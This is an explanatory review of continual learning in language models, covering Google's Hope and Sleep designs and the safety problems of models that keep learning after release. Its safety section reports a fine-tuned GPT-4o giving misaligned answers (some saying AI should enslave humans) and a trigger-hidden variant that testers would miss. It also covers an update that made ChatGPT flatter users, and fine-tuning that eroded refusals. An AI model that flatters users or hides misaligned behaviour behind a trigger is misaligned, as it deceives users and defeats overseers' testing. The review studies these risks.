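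The controller, System M, determines which of the two systems learns from what, and when. It receives a few summary signals, such as surprise, uncertainty or low energy, and opens or closes the connections among the two systems and a store of past episodes. It does not handle images or movements itself. Sleep is the clearest biological case, since the brain shuts off the senses and muscles while it replays memories. For today's language models, engineers do this work by hand, scheduling a long phase of text prediction and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning.

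They propose to fix System M in advance, as evolution might have done, and to search for a good version using two loops. In the inner loop, an agent lives a simulated life and learns. In the outer loop, a program scores the whole life and adjusts the starting state of all three systems for the next generation. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the search would need millions of lives, in realistic simulators that run faster than real time. A child's learning also looks less efficient if we count the evolution that made it possible.

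The studies of infants give good evidence that children learn in several ways and switch among them. They do not show that a separate controller in the brain handles the switching, let alone that a machine needs one. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed controller may seem "a bit extreme", since people also learn how to learn, for example at school, but they think a fixed controller could still account for this. Combinations of the two kinds of learning have worked very well in games, where engineers decided in advance how the two would interact, but the full design is still only an outline.

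Their suggestions for testing are easier to adopt. They propose counting how many attempts a person and a machine each need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech a machine needs to reach a child's level in a language. These tests would measure how fast a machine learns something new, which is closer to what Patel found lacking in his podcast tools than the retention measured by the digit benchmarks.

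### Companies

By the spring of 2026, the comparison with people had become a sales argument. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) liken language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos notes on his body. They were writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Thinking Machines Lab, according to Founder Park. The likeness is only partial, because a model with a long context window can hold several novels in context at once, and no amnesiac can keep that much in mind. In May, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described a surge of interest among researchers and a sense that continual learning is one of the largest gaps between people and AI, but added that the field had spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. A 2025 keynote, *What happens after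 we solve continual learning?*, warned that many alignment methods assume the model doesn't change.

The new companies disagree about where a system should store what it learns. Engram, whose founders spoke on Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as an employee of several years would. Trajectory, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, works on turning records of agents' past work into improvements. Devotion AI Labs, two of whose founders trained as computational neuroscientists, leaves the large model unchanged and trains small models on a client's workflows and its experts' corrections. The small models rewrite each request before it reaches the large model. So far the company has announced commercial discussions with large European companies but no measured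 results.

Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in 2026, is the most ambitious. They argue that the world is far more complex than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation. In their view, the agent does best to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is currently in. This argument for continual learning does not depend on a comparison with employees. Sutton said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning is continual. He is aiming for an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, like a human brain. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but his 2024 experiments with Dohare on that method did not test for forgetting.

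## Google's Hope and Sleep: language models designed after human memory

Google Research has published two designs for language models that keep learning, both with an overall structure based on the science of human memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and is aware of the immediate present but cannot form new long-term memories. Similarly, a released model has only what training stored in its weights and what is in its context window.

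The comparison to anterograde amnesia is accurate in that nothing a user types changes the model's weights, but it is less accurate about the cause. The patient has brain damage, whereas a developer freezes a model on purpose and could resume training at any time. Developers hold back because of the risk of catastrophic forgetting, which is not a symptom of anterograde amnesia.

The analogy also leaves open what to build. Neuroscientists distinguish two processes that make a memory last. Online consolidation begins right after learning, while the person is awake. Offline consolidation comes later, especially during sleep, through the replay that complementary learning systems theory describes. *Nested Learning* copies the online process, while *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same patient but copies the offline one.

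### Blocks that learn at different speeds

For the online design, Behrouz and colleagues draw on brain waves, the rhythms in which groups of neurons become active together. They associate fast gamma waves (30 to 150 cycles a second) with the senses, beta waves (13 to 30) with active thinking, and slow delta and theta waves (0.5 to 8) with learning and consolidation. They conclude that a system that keeps learning needs parts that run at different speeds.

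In their terms a transformer has only two speeds. Its attention layers, which work out how much each token should draw on earlier ones, adapt to every new token. Its feed-forward blocks, which hold the knowledge from pretraining, never change after release. The continuum memory system puts a chain of feed-forward blocks in place of one, with a different update rate for each. A block with chunk length *C* adds up the corrections from *C* tokens and then applies them all at once:

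new *θ* = *θ* − (*η*₁*g*₁ + *η*₂*g*₂ + … + *η*ₙ*g*ₙ), where *n* = *C*

Here *θ* is one of the block's weights, each *g* is the slope of the loss at one token, and each *η* is a step size. The weight doesn't change between updates.

A model might have three blocks with chunk lengths of 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. While it reads 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words of English, the fast block updates 256 times, the middle block 16 times and the slow block once. If the first 16 tokens each push a weight up by 0.001, the next 16 each push it down by 0.001, and the pattern repeats, the weight in the fast block rises by 0.016 and falls back again. In the middle block, the weight does not move because the pushes cancel over 256 tokens. If every token pushes upwards, the middle block's weight rises by 0.256 at each update. In a real network, each push also depends on the weights at the time. The slower blocks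 thus tend to keep what recurs, which is roughly the neocortex's role in complementary learning systems theory. Behrouz and colleagues add that if a fast block loses something, the model can partly recover it from a slower one.

The link to brain waves is weak. A brain wave's frequency is how often neurons are active together, while a block's frequency is how often its weights change. The ranges also differ. The fastest wave on the list is at most 300 times as fast as the slowest, while the chunk lengths shown in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* run from 16 tokens to 16 million, a millionfold range. An engineer could have reached the same design by noticing that weights can be updated at many rates between constantly and never.

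### Hope and its critics

Google built the Hope model to demonstrate the idea. Hope combines this chain with a form of Titans, an earlier Google design. Titans has a small memory module that updates its own weights when its input is surprising, and Hope's version also learns the rule for updating them.

The Decoder reports results for versions with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope's perplexity was about 13, against about 20 for a standard transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better. Hope's average score on a set of benchmarks was about 58, against 52 for the transformer. But Titans had already reached about 14 and 57, so most of the improvement came before the chain of blocks was added. These tests measure general language ability, not learning over time.

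*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Bing Liu, the textbook author, thought that Hope probably just forgot a little less, and told Transformer that the idea "was already around". The later Sleep paper somewhat supports him, because it explains update frequency with a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992, in which fast weights change at every step of a sequence and slow weights change once. Liu also objected that people still have to prepare such a model's data in neat packages and arrange which part updates when. He added that when several learning systems run at once, it becomes hard to tell which of them caused an error.

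Size is another limit. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed out that Google's largest current models probably have about a trillion weights, and thought Hope was still far from use beyond toy tasks. When an investor asked Behrouz how far his results went towards continual learning, he answered that they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

By 2026, Behrouz and colleagues had acknowledged that Hope's online consolidation only postpones forgetting. It uses the same fixed capacity for old and new knowledge, and it mainly strengthens what the model happens to use again. The update schedule also has a weakness. In the example above, all three blocks update together at token 4,096, so a fast block can lose its contents while the slower ones are also changing.

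### Sleep: moving knowledge before it is lost

To remedy this, they transfer what a block has learned to the next slower block just before each update. While "awake", the model reads input and its blocks update on their schedules. When a block is due for an update, the model stops taking input and "sleeps".

Each block in this design is a mixture of experts, meaning a set of small networks with a router that decides which of them will process a given token. Consolidation then takes three steps:

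1. The program computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands, with the fast block's current contents. The student has the fast block's new weights and, in the slower block, one newly activated expert. Training adjusts only this expert, until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's.
3. The program applies the new weights, clears the experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, and puts the new expert into service.

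Training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities is known as distillation. Suppose the fast block has picked up that a meeting is now on Thursday. At the point in a sentence where the day belongs, the teacher gives "Thursday" a probability of 90 per cent and the student gives it 20. A common measure of the mismatch is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

and training reduces it. Once the student gives "Thursday" 80 per cent, the measure is down to about 0.04. In the on-policy self-distillation that Patel favours, teacher and student share the same weights but have different contexts. Here their weights differ, so that the slower block can take over what the fast block is about to lose.

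Behrouz and colleagues distil a smaller model into a larger one, the reverse of the usual practice, and call this knowledge seeding. The larger model has an extra expert, which takes the same form as a LoRA adapter and so adds few parameters. The older weights stay frozen during the transfer.

Distillation alone was not enough, because the student had the knowledge but used it poorly. Behrouz and colleagues added a reinforcement-learning exercise in which the student continues the opening of a text written by the teacher. Half of the reward, say, depends on whether a separate model judges the meaning to be the same, and half on how closely the wording matches. If the teacher wrote "the meeting is on Thursday" and the student writes "the meeting is Thursday", one word out of five is missing. The wording scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and the meaning scores 1, so the total reward is their average, 0.9.

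The design shares a problem with older methods that add capacity for each task. A fast block can be cleared after every transfer because a slower block takes over its contents, but the slowest block has no slower one to transfer to. Over long use, it would have to keep growing or start overwriting what it has stored.

### Dreaming on self-written text

The second stage of sleep builds on SEAL, a method from the 2025 paper *Self-Adapting Language Models* by Adam Zweiger and others. As Behrouz and colleagues describe it, a model in SEAL writes its own training material. A copy of the model trains on that material, and if the copy then does better on a test, the original receives a reward. Over many rounds, the model gets better at writing useful training material.

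Behrouz and colleagues saw three drawbacks. Training a copy for every piece of text is expensive, repeated rounds cause forgetting, and the model writes only from combinations of knowledge that it already uses. Their version, which they call dreaming, works like this:

1. With some new information in its context, the model writes several texts, or "dreams". The router adds a randomly chosen expert to its usual choices, so that unrelated knowledge gets mixed in.
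2. The program estimates from the slope of the loss how much each dream would change the model. It keeps the most promising ones and a few random ones for variety.
3. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dream that is left.
4. A dream earns a reward of 1 if its copy improves on a test and 0 if it does not, and the model trains on the rewarded dreams.

They write that all this happens "without human supervision". That is true of the writing, but somebody has to choose the test for the fourth step. A benchmark comes with questions and answers, but there are none for a model that has just read a week of correspondence in an office. Patel's complaint that models cannot learn a job started with this kind of situation.

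### What the tests measured

The clearest experiment on dreaming tested whether a model could absorb facts. The models trained on passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, and then had to answer questions about the passages without seeing them. In the harder version, they trained on 200 passages in one run and had to answer 974 questions.

| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
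|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Sleep scored highest, but SEAL had already achieved most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The full version of Sleep beats SEAL by 2.2 and 3.0 points, while SEAL beats ordinary fine-tuning by 13.3 and 11.2. Without dreaming, Sleep loses most of its advantage. So the self-written study material matters most, and SEAL used it without any reference to sleep. The random mixing of experts, the part that most resembles a dream, adds about one point.

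On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, Sleep succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and SEAL in 72.5 per cent. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so Sleep's lead is 32 successes against 29. The researchers had also removed puzzles that the small model, which has a billion weights, could not solve in standard set-ups.

They tested consolidation by itself on contest mathematics. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. On-policy self-distillation without the new expert reached 76.6. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the lead over self-distillation is less than one problem, although averaging over 16 attempts makes it steadier. Most results support the paper's claim that every component contributes, but on the 2025 AIME the score was slightly higher without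 the reward for meaning, at 69.2 against 69.0.

Behrouz and colleagues cite a finding by Jeonghye Kim and others that self-distillation can make models express less uncertainty as they reason, and can cut their scores by up to 40 per cent on problems unlike the training material. Behrouz and colleagues expect their separate consolidation stage to reduce these risks, but contest problems cannot show whether it does.

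A test with two languages absent from pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, is more relevant to continual learning. When models learned one language after the other, those that relied on in-context learning lost most of their gains, and those given ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages badly. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, and versions with fewer stages did worse. This is the best support for the general idea of passing knowledge along a chain. In separate tests on long documents, results got worse when the slowest block updated more often, as one would expect if stability and plasticity trade off.

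Sleep also did best in tests that added new categories of text over time, beating elastic weight consolidation and InCA, a method that Liu helped develop. In a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, Liu reported that methods built on strong pretrained models can already reach the theoretical upper limit for continual learning. If that holds outside benchmarks, a better general model may help more than a special memory.

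The most striking result comes from BABILong, a benchmark that hides facts in very long texts. Hope with Sleep stayed close to perfect at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000. This comparison needs care because only Hope was trained for the benchmark. Without such training, Hope's score also dropped substantially.

Ordinary fine-tuning ran four times as fast as Sleep for the same number of steps, but took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same math scores. Neither figure measures how much compute one sleep would take for a large model with millions of users.

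Google publicised the method in a post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, Behrouz and Mirrokni wrote there that it works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. Viral accounts had described a model that makes itself smarter, a claim with some basis in the paper's abstract, which refers to models that "recursively improve themselves". The post mentions no product or release date, and Search Engine Journal reports that nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

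### Where the biology fits loosely

| Biological term | What the program does | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | Stops input when a block is due for an update | A count of tokens is the trigger, and the fastest memory "sleeps" most often |
| Hippocampus and neocortex | Passes knowledge from a faster block to a slower one | There can be more than two levels, and all are the same kind of network |
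| Replay in deep sleep | Trains the new expert on text that the model generates | The brain reactivates patterns from things that happened |
| New connections between neurons | Switches on a new expert | The weights are in the network from the start, but inactive |
| Pruning of connections | Clears all the experts added to the faster block | The brain removes some connections and keeps others |
| Dreaming in REM sleep | Trains copies on generated text and rewards what raises a test score | Nobody marks a sleeper's dreams |

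The text generated during consolidation is closer to Anthony Robins's 1995 method of replaying a network's own responses to random inputs than to anything recorded in the hippocampus. Behrouz and colleagues also report only as a hypothesis that REM sleep simulates future situations, yet they model a whole training stage for self-improvement on REM sleep.

The Google researchers compare two opposite designs for a growing model to the brain. They first cite the brain's ability to form new connections as the inspiration for adding weights. Later they explain that adding weights to a running program is awkward, so an engineer can include them from the beginning and keep them switched off. They write that this also fits the brain, because its capacity is fixed. Both statements about the brain may be fair, but since the analogy fits either design, it was not the reason for choosing one over the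 other.

The sleep comparison usefully drew attention to the moment before an update, when a system can still copy what it is about to lose, and the language test suggests that copying helps. The methods used for copying, which are distillation, low-rank experts and SEAL, already existed in engineering and did not depend on a theory of sleep.

### A different "sleep" with the same title

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* that they first called the paper "Language Models Need Sleep", unaware that Google's researchers had already posted one under that name. They changed the title to avoid confusion, but the ICML conference still lists the paper under the original one.

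They too start from the replay of memories during sleep, and from the observation that sleeping animals cannot respond to the world, so sleep must bring a benefit that outweighs the danger. But their method has almost nothing in common with Google's. They work with a hybrid network, in which some layers use attention and others keep a table of numbers, *S*, that stays the same size however long the text gets. The entries are known as fast weights. Each token changes the table according to a rule of this form:

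new *S* = *α* × *S* + *β* × *v* × *k*ᵀ

The vector *k* is a key, *v* is the value stored under it, and *α* and *β*, both between 0 and 1, control forgetting and writing. If both are close to 1, storing the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0) puts 2 and 5 into the table's first column, and looking up (1, 0) returns them. Storing (4, 1) under the key (0, 1) fills the second column and leaves the first unchanged. But if (4, 1) is stored under (1, 0) instead, looking up that key returns roughly (6, 6), and neither value can be recovered.

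Lee and colleagues found that such a table can fail long before it fills up, because the network has too little time to process what it is storing. They gave a network four strings of 24 zeros and ones, clearing the context window after each, and asked what the first digit of each string would be after a fixed rule had transformed it many times. Accuracy fell as the number of transformations rose, even though the amount to store stayed the same.

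Their sleep gives the network more time to process the text. When the context window is full, the program runs the same text through the network several times before clearing it, and each pass refines the table. Afterwards the model answers in a single pass, without extra delay. With 32 transformations, "exact accuracy" was about 10 per cent for a model that made one pass during sleep, about 20 for one that made two, and over 30 for those that made three or four. This measure presumably counts a case as correct only if all four digits are right, and guessing would get them all right about 6 per cent of the time.

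The researchers then tested two pretrained models on arithmetic problems of 2,000 to 3,300 tokens, padded with irrelevant text. On problems with six operations, four passes raised the accuracy of Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion weights, from 41.9 to 61.5 per cent. Six passes raised the accuracy of Jet-Nemotron, which has two billion weights, from 74.2 to 81.2 per cent. The gains were smaller on problems with eight operations. The computation needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the number of passes, and training can become unstable.

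These are good controlled experiments on a narrower problem than Google's. During training, the table starts empty for each new text, and no experiment tests whether a model keeps its old skills as it acquires new ones. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a November follow-up, notes that it was also unclear whether the mechanism would help models trained on ordinary web text adapt to new examples.

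Lee and colleagues store what their model consolidates during sleep in a recurrent memory, a table. Behrouz and colleagues classify this kind of memory as short-term, along with attention, so in Google's scheme it is one of the places that sleep is supposed to empty. Google's version of sleep changes the model's lasting weights by gradient descent, while Lee and colleagues leave those weights alone after training and change only the table.

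Sorrenti and colleagues had already used the word "sleep" for a third procedure. Kevin Lin and others had used it for a fourth, in which a language model works out answers to questions that users are likely to ask later. According to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's "dreaming" reviews past sessions and tidies an agent's stored notes.

All of these set aside a period for going over earlier material without new requests from users. That schedule comes from the sleep metaphor, which doesn't specify where to store the result, how long to keep it or what rule to use for writing it. Those choices determine whether a model still knows what it learned days later. The schedule is also optional for a machine. An animal has one brain, so it can't keep working while it sleeps, but a company can train one copy of a model while another answers questions.

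## Safety testing and alignment when a deployed model keeps learning

Safety testing depends on keeping the copy of a model in training separate from the copy in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle: a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and then deploys it. When a government's AI institute tests the model for dangerous capabilities, the model is fixed, so the findings hold until the next update.

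### What frozen weights give to safety

While the weights stay frozen, the model that testers examined is the model people use. If users report a fault, the developer can run the same weights on the same input to look for it, and compare versions to find out which update introduced it. The developer can then withdraw that version and restore the previous one, at least if the model runs on its own servers. (Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.)

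In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Keeping separate versions made the mistake easy to undo but did not help OpenAI detect it beforehand.

A system can keep learning even when its weights are frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes systems that adapt through their context, through an external store they can write to, and through changes to their weights. An agent that keeps notes in such a store may behave differently next month even if its model hasn't changed. People can read, correct or delete the notes, but they can't read a change to billions of weights in the same way. Removing one lesson from the weights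 is also much harder than deleting a note, because many facts share the same weights.

Freezing also stops users from retraining the model. Transformer points out that if a model updated whenever it received feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and enough well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

### When the tested model is no longer the model in use

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine learning students are taught to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". A model that learns after release breaks this rule, so "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore," as Transformer quotes her saying. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a report on the Davos panel, lists her as a researcher working on continual learning.

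The rule guards against a slightly different error: a model that has trained on its test gets too high a score, like a student who has seen the exam questions. Choi's conclusion holds even for a model that never sees a test question, because the old result came from weights that are no longer in use. "May not be valid" seems the right strength, because an old result is still some evidence about a model that has changed only a little, but nobody knows how much change would make it invalid.

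The AI researcher Stephanie Chan discussed this problem in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, which she gave at a conference on lifelong learning in 2025 and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. In her slides she writes that much of AI evaluation and alignment "goes out the window" when models become dynamic, and that this could hold up their deployment. One of her examples is the model card, which reports how a model did in tests before its release and so is little use if the model keeps changing.

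Her other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model to behave as people want. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to write answers that this network scores highly. The second network has learned only from the kinds of answers people compared. If the model later writes quite different ones, the scores may be wrong, and the developer will need new comparisons. People's preferences also change, which is one reason Chen and colleagues treat "continual alignment" as a separate stage of training.

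Learning in use could also multiply the number of models. If a company like Engram has 10,000 clients and puts each one's knowledge into the weights, it has 10,000 models to test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine rules that apply to individual models. A safe model could become unsafe if it accidentally unlearned its safety training or a malicious user poisoned the data it learned from.

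### How small risks add up

Suppose that each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking some behaviour that testers had approved, such as refusing to help build a weapon. The chance of at least one break in 1,000 updates is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Some products could reach 1,000 updates quickly. The autocomplete in Cursor goes through a cycle of release and data collection every one and a half to two hours, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. At that rate, 1,000 updates take two to three months. To keep the total risk down to 5 per cent, the chance of a break would have to be about 1 in 20,000 per update.

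The 63 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast for any real system, because the calculation assumes that every update carries the same risk and that the result of one update does not affect the next. The real risk may be lower or higher. If nine models in ten are never at risk and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each update, the average risk per update is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that a given model breaks within 1,000 updates is only about 10 per cent. A model that learns from the same users every day may instead shift in the same direction each time, so that every update leaves less margin for the next. If an attacker picks the training data, the risk is not random.

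### Further training that weakened safety

Experiments show that a single round of further training can badly damage a model's alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

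The control experiments suggest that the misalignment came from what the examples implied about the assistant rather than from the faulty code itself. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. In another version, the model gave misaligned answers only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so testers who did not know the trigger would have passed the model.

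No developer would choose such data for an update, but a coding assistant that learns from the code its users accept could end up training on code with security holes that nobody noticed. It's unclear whether that would have the same effect, since the bad examples would be mixed with many good ones.

Harmless data can weaken safety too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three small open models on four ordinary datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a standard collection that got past the model's safety training. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 2.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 3.2 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. The table gives the average rate over the four fine-tuning stages.

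| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Adapters that interfere little with each other (O-LoRA) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with a moderate pull on the weights | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which computes how strongly each example would change the weights and trains only on the 20% of examples whose effect is closest to the median. The examples with the largest effect typically required a very short answer from a model that usually gave long ones, so the difference in format alone may have helped to undo the safety training. Selecting examples at random achieved between a fifth and a half of the improvement, so the choice of examples mattered as well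 as their number.

Chan hopes that research on catastrophic forgetting will offer a starting point for keeping models aligned, but existing methods may offer only limited protection. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 but hardly helped LLaMA. On a more varied collection of attacks, the success rate against LLaMA was slightly higher with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning (31.0 per cent compared with 27.8 per cent).

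The results varied widely between stages, which the averages do not show. Bach and colleagues also intended some of the loss of refusals, since they put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals. Even their best method left LLaMA almost six times as easy to attack as before, and it increased computation by 51 per cent.

Bach and colleagues also measured how far a model's weights can be shifted in a random direction before it starts to comply with harmful requests. Earlier research had found that safety holds up under small shifts and then collapses abruptly, as though the safe settings lay in a basin with steep sides. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples reduced its score for the size of this basin from 78.5 to 57.0. A developer who tests only refusals might therefore see little change until the model is close to the edge. Measuring the basin would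 give an earlier warning, but the study repeated the measurement in 100 directions, which would take a lot of computation after every update.

These measurements all come from deliberate fine-tuning in a laboratory, so they don't show how fast a commercial model would drift if it learned from its users for months. Other routes to misalignment are so far supported only by arguments. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers a system that thinks about its values and reorganises them around one simple principle, as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. The system might then accept conclusions that almost everyone finds atrocious. This argument is an analogy with people and doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

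### The case for continual deployment

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a system can be the more dangerous choice. They have in mind systems that are too limited to find the best possible policy but still receive a trustworthy reward after release. Such a system should never stop learning, in their view, because its surroundings will not stay as they were in training:

1. The system itself changes them. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like.
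2. Outside conditions change, for example through the seasons, worn hardware or new regulations.
3. People change their minds about what they want from the system.
4. Situations arise that training did not cover, including rare disasters.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, and then the decline starts again. They make an exception for problems like checkers, which a program has solved completely. One objection is that people can test a fixed policy exhaustively before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues reply that the policy will still either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. They add that a learning system might adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

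Their evidence includes a simulation of a pendulum whose joint rusts. A controller with a fixed policy failed as friction built up, but one that kept learning did not. They also cite Cursor's autocomplete, which came to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, and a system Lyft introduced in 2021 that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results. Lyft's system brought in over $30 million more a year.

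Behdin and colleagues are right that a fixed system can become unsafe without changing. A language model with frozen weights will keep recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn since its training, unless it retrieves newer information. But it doesn't follow that learning in use is safer. As the world changes, testers can run a fixed model on new cases to find out where it fails, but if the model is changing too, they have to keep up with both changes. Behdin and colleagues give no evidence that human intervention causes more harm than automatic updates would.

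The commercial results measure acceptance and revenue, not safety. The two systems can do little harm, since a programmer can ignore a suggested edit and Lyft's system only chooses a driver. Neither has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so neither could lose that behavior through further learning.

The reward is another difficulty. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that people can trust, and acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt what the system learns. For a chatbot, the easiest reward to collect is the user's approval, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Nathan Lambert, who thought continual learning mattered little for capability, wrote that he would rather companies not offer it to the public at all while they have the wrong incentives. The publication Transformer, which quotes him, gives social media feeds as the existing example of a system that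 learns continuously from its users.

Cursor's practice suggests a compromise, since its system releases new versions in rapid succession and each could be tested before release. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they want the system itself to decide when and how to update. Their real disagreement with defenders of frozen weights is over this point, which is also the part of their proposal for which they have the least evidence.

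### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) gave a model some of that control. Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, received its graded answers to practice math problems and could read and change its own weights in a programming session. The software blocked gradient descent. The model could run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without an edit, then submit or withdraw the edit.

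The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 new problems. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran on until they hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. So the edit seems to have helped more by reducing these overlong answers than by improving the model's mathematics.

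In a separate test, the researchers took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one weight table with noise, after which the copy could not solve anything. The model found the damaged table and capped its extreme values, and accuracy recovered to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model.

Fan and colleagues write that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". In five of them, the model withdrew its edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that one of the three edits it submitted gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Smaller models in the same family did worse, and the version with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

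The experiments measured accuracy but did not test whether the edited model still refused harmful requests. The Rio Times, whose newsroom is automated, reports that the researchers want every self-made model to be evaluated for safety and then confirmed by a person before anyone uses it. The outlet had found no independent replication by 26 November.

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, edit itself, and an outer program kept the edits that improved its score on practice questions. In the best result, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent. But in one version of the set-up, random edits did as well on these problems as the model's own (32.8 per cent against 31.9). That version kept an edit if it led to at least one more correct answer across two batches of 32 questions and did not lower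 the score on either batch. Accuracy on separate questions fell in more than 40 per cent of the rounds that kept an edit.

The model's explanations for its edits were no help to a reviewer. For one edit, it gave the reason "The cost of one chair is $11," copied from an answer to a mathematics problem. Ling and colleagues used a very small model, and a larger one might give better explanations. Still, anyone who approves such edits shouldn't rely on the model's reasons and needs to check the edits with tests that the model did not use to choose them.

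### Safeguards at each update

Software engineers run regression tests after every change to check that what worked before still works. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose doing this for language models, with one permanent set of test requests and one fresh set. They define drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, a new version answers six that the old one refused and refuses six that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the drift is 1.2 per cent, and a person can review all 12 cases. The measure does not detect changes in the content of an answer, and Abbas and colleagues have not tested it in experiments.

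No set of tests covers everything. If regression tests catch 90 per cent of the breaks assumed in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 updates is still nearly 10 per cent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which covers models that control robots, describes exhaustive testing as impractical because a robot can meet so many different situations. It recommends smaller sets of well-chosen tests, plus monitoring after release.

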